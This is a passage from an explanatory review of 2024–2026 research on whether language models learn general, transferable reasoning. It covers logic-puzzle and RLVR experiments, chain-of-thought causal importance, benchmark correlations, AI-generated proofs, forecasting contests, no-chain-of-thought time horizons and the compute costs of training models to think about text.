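In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a more realistic starting point, a 124-million-parameter model pretrained on 20 billion tokens of mostly web text. They trained it on about 796,000 worked solutions to logic puzzles, written by a conventional solver program. Each puzzle lists some people, their best friends and the occupied floors of a tower, and the model has to work out who lives on which floor.

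The clues often identify people indirectly. The worked solutions included clues about "Ava's best friend" and about the person on the highest floor, but never about the best friend of the person on the highest floor. In one test puzzle, the best friend of the best friend of the person on the highest floor lives 8 floors below Maya. Nora lives on the highest floor, floor 40. Her best friend is Mia, and Mia's best friend is Felix, who lives on floor 29, so Maya must live on floor 37. The model has seen each kind of lookup before, but never chained in this way.

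The model solved 87% of the puzzles that had 8 or 9 people and used only the demonstrated kinds of clue. The table shows how it did on puzzles with new combinations, before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers.

| Puzzles with new combinations | One attempt, before | One attempt, after | 16 attempts, before | 16 attempts, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–9 people | 1.9% | 24.5% | 12.8% | 73.5% |
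| 10–11 people | 0.03% | 16.9% | 0.4% | 64.8% |
| 12 people | 0% | 5.6% | 0% | 35.9% |

The model may already have had a fair amount of the ability to combine known steps, even though its score fell from 87% to 1.9%. Each of these puzzles needs a new combination two to four times, and a single mistake ruins the answer. If a puzzle needs three and the model gets each one right 28% of the time, it will solve only about 2% of the puzzles. Reinforcement learning could build on that ability.

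The first row shows that a model can learn the new combinations from answers alone once it has seen worked solutions for the parts. It doesn't show transfer after training, because the reinforcement learning included those combinations. The last row does test transfer to longer problems, since no stage of training included puzzles with 12 people. The model sometimes solved them, but much less often than puzzles of the sizes it had trained on.

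More training on the worked solutions did not always help. A model trained for four passes through them scored 91% on the demonstrated clues, against 87% for a model trained for two. After reinforcement learning, however, the four-pass model reached only 15% on the new combinations, compared with 25% for the two-pass model. These are averages over two runs, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

Training on the puzzle solutions also made the model much worse at predicting ordinary text. Its prediction error on web text rose from 2.5 to 12.4 nats per token. Assigning equal probability to all of the roughly 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have given a lower error, about 10.8. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by mixing the solutions into the last part of pretraining and into the reinforcement learning. Their best mixed models kept a web-text error of about 2.5 and also did better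 on the puzzles, including those with 12 people. The method that transferred best in this study therefore kept supplying worked examples throughout training.

### A method that disappears on harder problems

A model can also learn a good method and still fail because it stops using it. *Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (Pang and Wang, 2026) reports a clear case. The model is given an output and the code of a function that turns one string of digits into another, and it has to find several different inputs that produce that output.

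In a small example, the function replaces each digit with its difference from the next digit, ignoring the sign, and the last digit wraps around to the first. The output is 22. If the input is the two digits $a$ and $b$, the conditions are

$$|a-b| = 2, \qquad |b-a| = 2$$

These amount to the same condition, so any two digits that differ by 2 are correct, such as 20, 31 or 42. Pang and Wang call this method derivation. The alternative is enumeration, in which the model guesses a complete input, checks it and guesses again. Enumeration works reasonably well here because 16 of the 100 possible inputs are correct.

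Guessing becomes impractical as the strings get longer. A six-digit input has a million possibilities. Derivation reduces these to at most 10 × 2⁵ = 320 candidates, because choosing the first digit leaves at most two options for each of the next five.

Pang and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with RLVR on 18 functions of this kind, with outputs of 4 to 6 digits and two inputs to find. They tested it on functions it hadn't seen and classified its reasoning with another language model, whose labels matched human labels on 96 of 100 responses. At the output lengths used in training, the trained model used derivation in 85% of its responses and answered correctly about 90% of the time. This is modest transfer, because the functions were new but built from similar operations.

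They then made the problems harder in several ways. When the model had to find three to six inputs instead of two, accuracy stayed above 80%. With longer outputs, the model derived a solution in fewer than half of its responses. The largest change used functions whose input and output differ in length, and accuracy fell to 6%. In most of the failures, the model got stuck in a loop, guessing digits until it ran out of room. Neither of the usual explanations for such a failure applies, because the model evidently could derive solutions and its training had not rewarded cheating.

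The remedy was to add a second kind of problem, no more similar to the test problems than the first, in which every output has exactly one possible input. For example, a function might reverse the digits and add 1 to each, so an output of 253 can only come from 241. The table shows how the original model and one trained on an equal mix of both kinds performed on the problems with changed lengths, averaged over three runs.

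| Training problems | Responses using derivation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Several possible inputs | 48% | 5% |
| Equal mixture with single-input problems | 93% | 22% |

The two models were about equally accurate on the familiar problems. Adding more functions of the original kind did not help, so greater variety doesn't explain the improvement.

Pang and Wang explain it by how a reward for the final answer affects individual steps. Let $p(s_t)$ be the chance that the model will finish correctly from the point it has reached after $t$ tokens. Averaged over many attempts, reinforcement learning credits each token with the change it makes to that chance:

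$$\Delta p_t = p(s_{t+1}) - p(s_t)$$

Suppose only one of 1,000 three-digit inputs is right and the model has room for 100 more guesses. Its chance of finding the right input is 10%. After a wrong guess, it has 99 guesses for 999 candidates, so the chance falls to 9.9%. If it instead works out one digit, only 100 candidates remain and it can try them all, so the chance rises to nearly 100%. When many inputs are right, guessing succeeds much more often, and the difference in credit between derivation and guessing shrinks. Problems with a single right input therefore reward derivation more clearly, even though nobody checks the steps.

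This account explains which method training favours on the training problems, but not why a model that uses derivation 85% of the time should drop it when the problem changes. A simple classifier could predict the original model's method from its internal activity before the model had written any reasoning. Its accuracy was significantly better than chance, even after allowing for which function and test the problem came from. For the mixed model, the classifier could predict the method only after the model had written out an analysis of the function. The original model may have been choosing its method from superficial features of the problem, but this correlation is weak evidence about what caused the choice.

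Using the right method is not enough either. The mixed model used derivation on nearly all the hardest problems and still got more than three quarters of them wrong. When the mix had three single-input problems for every ordinary one, the model used derivation even more often, but its accuracy fell because it made more mistakes in carrying it out. In one response, it worked through the first few digits, wrote that it would solve the rest "similarly", and gave two wrong answers.

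Pang and Wang also tested for transfer to a new domain by giving both models six sets of mathematics problems. The average score was 35.1% before training, 35.9% for the original model and 39.8% for the mixed one. Nearly 90% of the mixed model's gain comes from nine additional correct answers on three sets with only 30 or 40 problems each, so the apparent transfer from digit strings to mathematics is uncertain.

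The main result comes from a single model that had already had instruction training and is much smaller and older than current systems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct never learned the task well enough for a comparison, and a newer Qwen model reached 98% on the familiar problems after only 20 training steps. The collapse shows that high accuracy and sound reasoning on familiar problems don't guarantee transfer, but it doesn't show how often newer and larger models lose a method in this way.

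### Whether the written steps do the work

In all these tests, researchers treat the written steps as a record of how the model got its answer. If the answer doesn't depend on the steps, a higher score after training is poor evidence that the model has learned to reason before answering.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measured this dependence by cutting a chain of thought short and forcing the model to answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability it gives its eventual answer after the first $k$ of $T$ tokens. Their measure of causal importance is the average distance from the final probability:

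$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T} \mathrm{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

The function JS is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If the model gives its answer a probability of 90% before writing anything and 95% at the end, the score is close to zero, and the steps contribute little to the answer. If the answer stays unlikely until the last few steps, the score is high.

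A second measure, called sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning contains enough information for a different language model to follow it without seeing the question. That model reads the reasoning with the final answer removed, once with the question and once without it. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the model reaches the same answer both times.

Yu and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-3B on 40 separate tasks from a collection of automatically checked puzzles. Training generally improved accuracy, but causal importance fell on 19 of the tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. In geometry problems, the model began to write out slopes and equations and then use them. When it had to rotate and crop grids of numbers, its accuracy improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

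The most convincing evidence is a control in which the same model was trained to answer directly. Direct answering was on average 5 percentage points more accurate than reasoning first on tasks where both measures ended up low, but 18 points less accurate on the other tasks. So the measures identify cases where the model did not need its written steps.

But a low score can have other causes. If a model finds the answer a third of the way through the chain and spends the rest checking it, most of the cuts won't change the answer, so the score will be low even though the early steps were essential. The results also don't apply to calculations too long to fit within a network's layers, where He and colleagues found that models depend heavily on their written steps.

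On eight tasks where both measures had fallen close to zero, Yu and colleagues fine-tuned the model before RLVR on worked examples of reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. With 64 examples, causal importance after RLVR rose from about 0.05 to about 0.4. Accuracy had levelled off near 30% without examples, but reached roughly 50% to 63% by the end of the runs with more examples.

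Without any worked examples, adding either measure to the reward made the reasoning steps more important and clearer, but accuracy stayed about the same. Training can therefore make a model rely on its written reasoning without making it better at the task. The worked examples seem to have supplied methods that the model would not have found from the rewards.

### Altered benchmarks

An older argument against transfer is that models do worse when familiar test questions are altered. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), by Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, turned GSM8K questions into templates and varied the names and numbers. Scores fell when the numbers changed, and fell much further when a question contained an irrelevant remark, such as that some of the kiwis someone had picked were smaller than average. Mirzadeh and colleagues took this as a sign that the models were matching patterns. Harder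 arithmetic could explain part of the drop when the numbers changed, but the irrelevant remarks exposed a real weakness in the models of the time.

*The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), also from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi once the puzzles reached a certain size. Alex Lawsen pointed out in a reply that the number of moves doubles with each added disc, so 15 discs need 32,767 moves, and writing them all out can exceed a model's output limit. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the study also had no solution.

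Later models have far surpassed the ones tested in both studies, so the scores are now mainly of historical interest. The objection about length is still worth applying to newer work. Pang and Wang's model also reached the length limit on many hard problems, but their mixed model did much better under the same limit, so the limit alone can't explain the first model's failure.

### Self-play without any text

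The most extreme attempt to learn something transferable, *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026), used no rationales or ordinary text. It started with two small transformers with random parameters. One, the generator, wrote short programs in a minimal programming language. The other, the learner, practised predicting the bytes those programs output when run.

The difficulty is in deciding which programs to reward. A reward for output that is hard to predict would favour random noise. Cowsik and colleagues instead reward a program when training on its output $y$ would affect the learner along the same lines as its recent training:

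$$r = \left|\left\langle \nabla L(y),\; P \odot \delta\theta \right\rangle\right|$$

Here $\nabla L(y)$ describes how the prediction error on $y$ depends on the learner's parameters, $\delta\theta$ is the change in those parameters over the second half of training so far, and $P$ rescales each parameter as the training algorithm does. Output that the learner has mastered gives almost no gradient, and the gradients from noise tend not to align with anything it has learned.

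The generator soon found programs for recognizable sequences. By round 512, it had written one that outputs the Fibonacci numbers. Picking programs at random would be expected to take more than 53,000 rounds to find such a program.

As Cowsik and colleagues used more compute, the learner's prediction error also fell steadily on text, images, music and speech, none of which it had trained on. It could also learn six simple tasks from examples in its input. After enough examples, it was almost always right at reversing a string, looking up an item in a list and following the contents of a stack. It could learn to find the larger or smaller of two numbers and to add them. It got the lower half of each number's binary digits right after about four examples and the upper half after about eight.

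Cowsik and colleagues suggest that natural data teaches a model both particular facts and general patterns such as copying, repetition and nesting, while self-play can teach only the patterns. Computation on random programs cannot teach a model the capital of France, for example, so they expect the prediction error to level off at a higher value than with real text. The experiments are small, with fewer than 25 million parameters per model, and they used some real data indirectly, because the researchers chose training settings by checking the error on web text and DNA.

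Lower prediction error does not by itself show that a model has learned to reason. An untrained model does not yet predict that a byte it has just seen is likely to appear again, so learning to notice repetition will improve its predictions of almost anything. In the same study, models trained on strings from artificial grammars predicted text and code better than the self-play models did, but they were good at only one of the six tasks. Those tasks test only whether the learner can infer a simple rule and apply it directly, and it never writes intermediate steps.

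## What frontier models show about general reasoning ability

Researchers who run controlled tests know exactly what a model practised, but they use small models and narrow tasks. Frontier models, the most capable at any given time, have been tested far more broadly. However, their developers disclose little about the training, which very probably includes rationales written by people and by other models. Observations of frontier models are therefore evidence about how general a model's reasoning can become, but they can't show whether it could have learned to reason without worked examples.

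### One ability or several

If models differ mainly in one general ability, the models that do best on one test should also do best on others. Rank correlation measures how far this is true. Rank $n$ models on each of two tests, and let $d_i$ be the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Spearman's version is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when the orders are reversed, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose five models finish in the order A, B, C, D, E on one test and B, A, C, E, D on the other. Four of them move by one place, so the squared differences in rank add up to 4 and the correlation is 1 − (6 × 4)/(5 × 24), or 0.8.

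The research group Epoch AI calculated the rank correlation for every pair in a set of 17 benchmarks and found a median of 0.73. When it sorted the benchmarks into mathematics, coding, reasoning and other, the median was 0.79 for pairs in the same category and 0.68 for pairs in different categories (one sentence in its write-up swaps the two figures). A model's rank in mathematics therefore predicts its rank in coding almost as well as it predicts its rank on another mathematics test. Epoch AI cites these correlations as a reason for combining the benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

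The correlations are weaker evidence of a general ability than they look, because the models come from different years. Suppose five models from 2023 and five from 2025 take two tests. Every newer model beats every older one on both, but within each year the models' rankings on the two tests are random. The rank correlation will still average 0.76, which is above the median that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI acknowledges this problem and gives the example of a benchmark with scores for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Almost any test would put those two in the same order. Some pairs of benchmarks have as few as five models in common. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would be a better test of a general ability.

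Even among models of the same age, a high correlation between scores in different subjects wouldn't show that training in one subject improves performance in another. A company with a large budget can pay for training in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and the scores would then rise together even if nothing transferred between subjects.

Adding people to the comparison causes more trouble for the single score. Most people solve nearly all the abstract visual puzzles in tests such as ARC-AGI but do little better than chance on the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while many models show the opposite pattern. No single scale can fit both, because on a single scale the harder test is harder for everyone. A 2026 extension of the Epoch index therefore gives each test-taker, human or model, four abilities $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_4$. Its expected score on a test has roughly the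 form

$$g + (1-g)\,\sigma\!\left(\sum_{k=1}^{4} a_k\theta_k - b\right)$$

Here $g$ is the score from guessing, $b$ is the test's difficulty, $a_k$ is how much the test draws on ability $k$, and $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. The four abilities correspond roughly to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge and reasoning, long tasks carried out by agents, and older question-answering tests. On this index, the best models of August 2026 scored higher in science than every group of people. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed the average person but were still behind experts.

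There is nothing special about having four abilities. The data covered only 6% of the possible combinations of test-taker and test, and repeated fits produced different abilities until the modellers added assumptions, such as that experts are at least as good as ordinary people at everything. Even then, four of the ten runs placed the human groups differently. But the raw scores also show the reversal between puzzles and science, which suggests that if frontier models have a general ability, it isn't the same one people have. The reversal is weaker evidence about whether the models' own skills rise and fall together.

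### Proofs of open problems

Models may have seen a benchmark's answers in training, and altered benchmarks have shown that a high score can depend on familiar wording. An open problem in mathematics has no known answer that could have leaked into the training data.

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to a large number of mathematical problems. *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026) reports that a single internal model produced the results, mostly from one standard prompt and with an average of three hours' computation per solution. OpenAI had tried about 4,000 problems, and the results fall into 372 families, so most attempts probably failed. The successes range from number theory and algebraic geometry to quantum computing, so the model is unlikely to have learned a routine for just one kind of problem.

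One of them is a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems are hard for computers. It concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of either one determines the other. If some solution satisfies every rule, it is easy to find by guessing one value and following the consequences. The conjecture is about puzzles whose best solution breaks a few rules. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains that even a poor approximation can then be extremely hard to find.

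The first expert reaction came from Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked towards a proof for years. In *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), her husband quotes the messages she sent that evening. Proofs in this area usually represent each value in a highly redundant code, so that a checker can test it by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the AI's proof uses a "completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, rather than either of the two codes familiar to specialists. If she is right, the model did more than combine known parts, because the central object in the proof was new to a specialist.

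This was a first reading, however, and Moshkovitz found the paper so badly written that she needed an AI model to piece together some of its claims. Aaronson wrote the next day that people had understood almost none of the new proofs. People may also have been closer to solving the problem than its fame suggests. Quanta Magazine reports that three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

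The models' contribution is harder to separate from people's in the work on fluids. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Nearly two months later, mathematicians were still working out how the proof works, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge found that the paper and the version written for Lean, a program that checks every logical step, contain different arguments. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggests that its models may have found two different proofs. Either way, the written explanation isn't a reliable guide to the argument the computer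 checked. Yu and colleagues found something similar on a small scale, when models' answers did not depend on their written steps.

Experts have said more about a related result from the same week. Levent Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster proved blowup for the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, with substantial help from AI. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) traces their strategy to earlier work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. The construction adds a small, rapidly varying ripple to one part of a flow, and the flow amplifies the ripple exponentially until the ripple dominates. The construction then adds a still finer ripple to it. Earlier versions needed an outside force that was not fully smooth. The new work made that force smooth, which is a major advance, but the central idea came from people.

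In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster removed the outside force for Navier–Stokes, and with Matei Coiculescu they did the same for Euler. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the AI assistance as heavy, but we can't tell from this description which ideas came from a model. Alpöge has been more specific about the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, that he and Anthropic's model Claude produced the same day. He chose the approach and steered Claude towards a simpler version of the problem. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* (2026) quotes him as saying that Claude then "far outpaced me".

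Earlier in 2026, an OpenAI model produced a smaller result that is easier to interpret. It disproved a conjecture in discrete geometry with a construction whose main ingredients came from algebraic number theory. OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture* calls this connection surprising. Applying a tool from one field to a problem in another is the kind of recombination that Song and colleagues tested with logic puzzles, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what this model had been trained on.

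Another reason the proofs are better evidence than benchmark scores is that a model can guess a three-digit AIME answer but not a long proof that passes a line-by-line check. The proofs are weaker evidence of reliability because, as Hindustan Times points out, a model may propose thousands of flawed arguments before one passes. Those failures hardly matter when a proof checker can pick out the good argument.

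### Forecasting events nobody could look up

Forecasting contests test models where no such checker exists. Entrants give probabilities for events such as elections, company results and new laws, and the organizers score the forecasts once the outcomes are known. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) points out that this protects against contamination, because the answers don't exist when the models make their forecasts.

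Metaculus also regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the bot team's average score relative to the professionals, where zero would be a tie.

| Season | Bot team's score against professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
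| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The last gap, 0.26 points, is far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). These figures imply a standard error of about 3 points, so either team could really be ahead by around 6. The data do rule out a gap as large as the one in 2025. People kept a clearer lead in the individual rankings. The top four entrants were all professionals, although professionals held only six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring.

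The gap has also nearly closed in two other comparisons. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that, on the institute's own benchmark, the best systems had probably caught up with superforecasters, who are people with an exceptional forecasting record.

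This looks like transfer, because most of the bots run on general-purpose language models. But their developers have also given them a lot of help. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes some systems that have several models debate a question and others that use paywalled data. Developers can also give a bot only the information available before some past event, check its forecast, change its instructions and try again. This amounts to practice on questions with known answers, even if it doesn't change the underlying model. General-purpose models without such help are about six months behind the specialized systems, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. If so, most of the ability comes from the general model, and the extra help only makes it available slightly sooner.

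Some of that ability may be fast research more than good judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (Telling the Future, 2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a model can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, Preseen's system read Amharic election results in official Ethiopian documents. A careful person with unlimited time might do just as well, but the model can still choose what to look for and turn what it finds into a sensible probability.

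Performance has also dropped when the form of the question changed. Conditional questions ask how one event would affect the chance of another, for example how an election result would affect the stock market. About a year before Astral Codex Ten described the work, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI forecasters did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. The models of the time did not seem to fully understand such questions. Forecasting experts expected gradual improvement, and the institute was preparing a new test.

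### Which explanations survive

Proofs and forecasts together rule out the simplest sceptical explanation, that models score well only because they have memorized the answers. They are also strong evidence against the view that models have learned only the format of tests, because a multiple-choice exam, a 100-page proof and a probability for next month's election have almost no format in common.

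A more careful sceptic could still argue that frontier models might have many separate skills, each learned from its own practice, and look general because developers have covered so many subjects. Ruis and colleagues found something like this in much smaller models, where documents that helped with slopes didn't help with arithmetic. New proofs don't refute this view, because developers can train models on enormous numbers of mathematics problems, and a new proof can be made up of familiar kinds of steps. The unfamiliar code Moshkovitz described is evidence against the narrowest form of the view, that a model can only reuse complete methods, but she is one expert discussing one proof.

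A second possibility is that the ability is general, but only in areas where a computer can check the work. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* suggests that models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. The forecasting results make this possibility less likely, because nothing checks a forecast while a model is writing it. They don't rule it out, because developers could have trained models on past questions with known outcomes. The best evidence would be strong performance on a kind of task that developers had not trained for and couldn't score automatically, but identifying such a task requires knowing what the training contained.

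### How much reasoning happens without written steps

The proofs and forecasts come from models that write at length before answering. Their success could come from these written steps or from a better network that does more without them, and the two can improve at different speeds. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured what models can do without written steps.

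They tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 benchmarks covering mathematics, coding, knowledge, the use of tools and several safety-related skills. Prompts and restrictions on the output format stopped the models from writing any reasoning before they answered. The researchers then related each model's success rate to how long a person needs for the question, using a curve of the form

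$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as questions get longer, and $h$ is the model's time horizon, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If $h$ is 3 minutes and $\beta$ is 1, the model gets 75% of one-minute questions right and 25% of nine-minute ones.

Without writing out its steps, GPT-5.5 had a time horizon of about 3 minutes, and the horizon of frontier models working this way had doubled every 373 days since 2019. Ward and colleagues compare this with a doubling time of 182 days for models that could write out their steps, which the evaluation group METR measured on software tasks. That doubling time has been even shorter since 2024. They find that the two trends separate after GPT-4, and they attribute most of the progress since then to written reasoning rather than to more reasoning inside a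 single pass through the network.

This is plausible, but the comparison is rough. The 95% interval for the doubling time without written steps is 167 to 691 days, which includes METR's 182. The tasks also differ, since METR used software projects and Ward and colleagues mostly used short questions. A better test would be to give the same models the same questions with and without written steps.

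Human time is also an awkward measure of difficulty. The researchers had measured times for some benchmarks and ran small trials for others, but for the rest they used estimates from Claude Opus 4.7. The trend was roughly the same when they used only questions with measured times. They also tried a measure that involves no people, the number of tokens in the shortest successful chain of thought from eight attempts by OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini. By this measure, GPT-5.5 could answer questions that took o3-mini about 1,500 tokens of reasoning, and the doubling time was 437 days, with a narrower interval of 341 to 571.

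The most obvious worry is memorization. A person might take three minutes to work out something that a model simply remembers, and newer models remember more. Ward and colleagues accept that some of their questions test factual recall, but argue that many others depend heavily on reasoning, so the overall figure tracks reasoning well, if imperfectly. The token measure also helps, because if o3-mini remembers a fact too, it needs few tokens to state it, and the question counts as short. But it doesn't help with questions that o3-mini had to work out and GPT-5.5 had memorized. Doubling times within individual subjects ranged from 246 to 387 days, so the growth doesn't come from a single subject in which recall matters.

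The horizon may also be too low, because reasoning models usually write before they answer and may do badly when they can't. Ward and colleagues therefore treat it as a lower bound. If the trend continued, the horizon would reach about 25 minutes by 2030. But we can't safely assume the trend will continue for questions that need a long chain of dependent steps, because network depth is limited.

### Carrying out a long calculation

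Written steps make the largest difference when a task is long. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) separated the ability to carry out a plan from the ability to make one. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99, and asked it to keep a running total as they named words. If "apple" is worth 25 and "chair" is worth −40, the total after both is −15. The model needs no outside knowledge and doesn't have to decide what to do next.

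A small rate of error matters a great deal here. If a model gets each step right with probability $p$ and never corrects a mistake, the number of steps it can complete half the time is

$$H = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

If errors are independent, a model with 99% accuracy per step has a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. At 99.9% accuracy, it has the same chance of completing 693. An improvement barely noticeable on a benchmark of short questions can therefore make tasks ten times longer feasible. Real models did worse than this calculation suggests. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word, but when it had to answer without written steps, it made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of the runs.

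One reason is that errors lead to more errors. When Sinha and colleagues replaced a model's earlier answers with wrong ones, its accuracy at turn 100 of the task fell as the share of wrong answers rose. Larger models had the same weakness, but the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer did not fall, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They may have avoided the problem partly by ignoring their previous answers, since removing the earlier turns also helped models that did not reason first.

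In another test, each model received many words at once and had to give the total in a single reply. Its score was the largest number of words at which it was right at least 80% of the time. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words, and none of the large models tested got past six. DeepSeek-R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base model, handled over 100 words. Among other reasoning models of 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

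The two DeepSeek models are the most informative pair because they share a base model, but they differ in training as well as in whether they write steps. Models without reasoning training also got much further when the prompt asked for steps, so writing steps accounts for a good part of the difference. Taking a majority vote among several direct answers helped very little. This fits the theory, in which extra attempts don't lengthen the calculation any one attempt can do.

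The results also change how to interpret some earlier failures. In the Tower of Hanoi tests, models often followed the correct procedure for many moves before making a mistake. Sinha and colleagues argue that these models have a method but can't carry it out reliably for long enough. More reliable steps would fix this weakness without any new kind of reasoning.

Adding up numbers is much simpler than most long projects, where a model has to choose its actions and can often undo a mistake. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary for long work but not sufficient. The task also isn't a strict test of network depth, because a network could in principle add all the numbers in parallel. DeepSeek-V3's failure at four words therefore reflects what it had learned to compute without writing out steps, and a differently trained model of the same depth might get much further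 the same way.

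## What each answer implies for forecasts

Most forecasts of machine reasoning extend a trend, such as the growing length of tasks models can complete. How long a trend can last depends on which resource developers would run out of first, and that depends on what models need in order to learn to reason.

### Three possible limits

If a model can learn to reason from any text, developers need only text and compute to improve its reasoning. People have written about almost every subject, so reasoning should improve in all of them at about the same time, including history and contract law, where no program can check an answer. A developer could test this by training a model to think about ordinary pages without answer keys, then checking whether it reasons better about legal disputes. The developer would have to compare it with a model trained on the same pages without thoughts, because training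 on the text alone produced most of RLP's gain in mathematics.

If models need checkable answers, progress depends on the supply of problems and checkers. A model trained with GRPO learns nothing from a problem that every attempt solves, so it needs harder problems as it improves. Epoch AI's 2025 forecast, *How far can reasoning models scale*, warned that progress could stall if developers could not find, write or generate enough varied problems. Long tasks make the shortage worse, because an attempt at a month-long project takes a month to produce a single success or failure. If answers must be checkable, mathematics and programming should pull further ahead of other subjects as developers spend more on RLVR. Another subject should start to catch up once someone builds a reliable checker for it.

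If models need rationales, they can improve only as fast as skilled people or stronger models supply them. Learning from a stronger model takes very little compute. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning first imitated reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and by Epoch AI's estimate its reinforcement learning then used less than 0.01% as much compute as its pretraining. NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra imitated DeepSeek-R1 and reached similar scores, with reinforcement learning that used less than 1% as much compute as pretraining. But if models could learn only from rationales, those that imitate stronger models would level off near them, and the best models would improve more slowly once problems became too hard for people to write solutions. The recent proofs of open problems count against the strictest version of this view, because nobody had a solution for the models to copy.

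### What it would cost to think about ordinary text

Text is cheap, but thoughts about it are not. Suppose a developer picks one token in 1,000 and has the model write 16 thoughts there, each 2,000 tokens long. If $f$ is the share of tokens that get thoughts, $n$ the number of thoughts and $L$ their length, the model writes

$$f \times n \times L = \frac{1}{1000} \times 16 \times 2000 = 32$$

tokens for every token of text. The model has to write each thought token, at about a third of the cost of training on one, and then train on it. The thoughts would therefore take about 43 times as much compute as ordinary pretraining on the same text.

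The numbers are illustrative, and changing any one of them greatly changes the total. The last row resembles Quiet-STaR's approach of many very short thoughts.

| Tokens that get thoughts | Thoughts at each | Length of a thought | Tokens written per token of text | Compute, as a multiple of pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 2,000 | 32 | 43 |
| 1 in 100 | 16 | 2,000 | 320 | 427 |
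| 1 in 10,000 | 16 | 2,000 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4 | 2,000 | 8 | 11 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 200 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| Every token | 2 | 12 | 24 | 32 |

DeepSeek-V3's pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, so the plan in the first row would need 1.4 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI estimated that the largest training runs at the time of its forecast used more than 10²⁶. A frontier developer could therefore have had enough compute for the plan with a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, but probably not with a much larger one. The plan would take more hardware time than the operation count suggests, because hardware usually runs less efficiently when a model writes text than when it trains on it.

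If thoughts took this much compute, developers would run out of compute long before they ran out of text. They could use less by adding thoughts only at tokens that are hard to predict, as in RPT, or only near the end of pretraining. With thoughts for the last 1% of DeepSeek-V3's 14.8 trillion tokens, the model would write about 4.7 trillion tokens, which would add 43% to the compute used for pretraining. Shorter thoughts would reduce compute just as much, but in RLP, limiting thoughts to 64 tokens made the model worse.

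The amount of compute required doesn't rule out learning to reason from ordinary text, but compute used to generate thoughts about text can't also be used for other purposes, such as attempting problems with known answers.

### Ord's case for a slowdown

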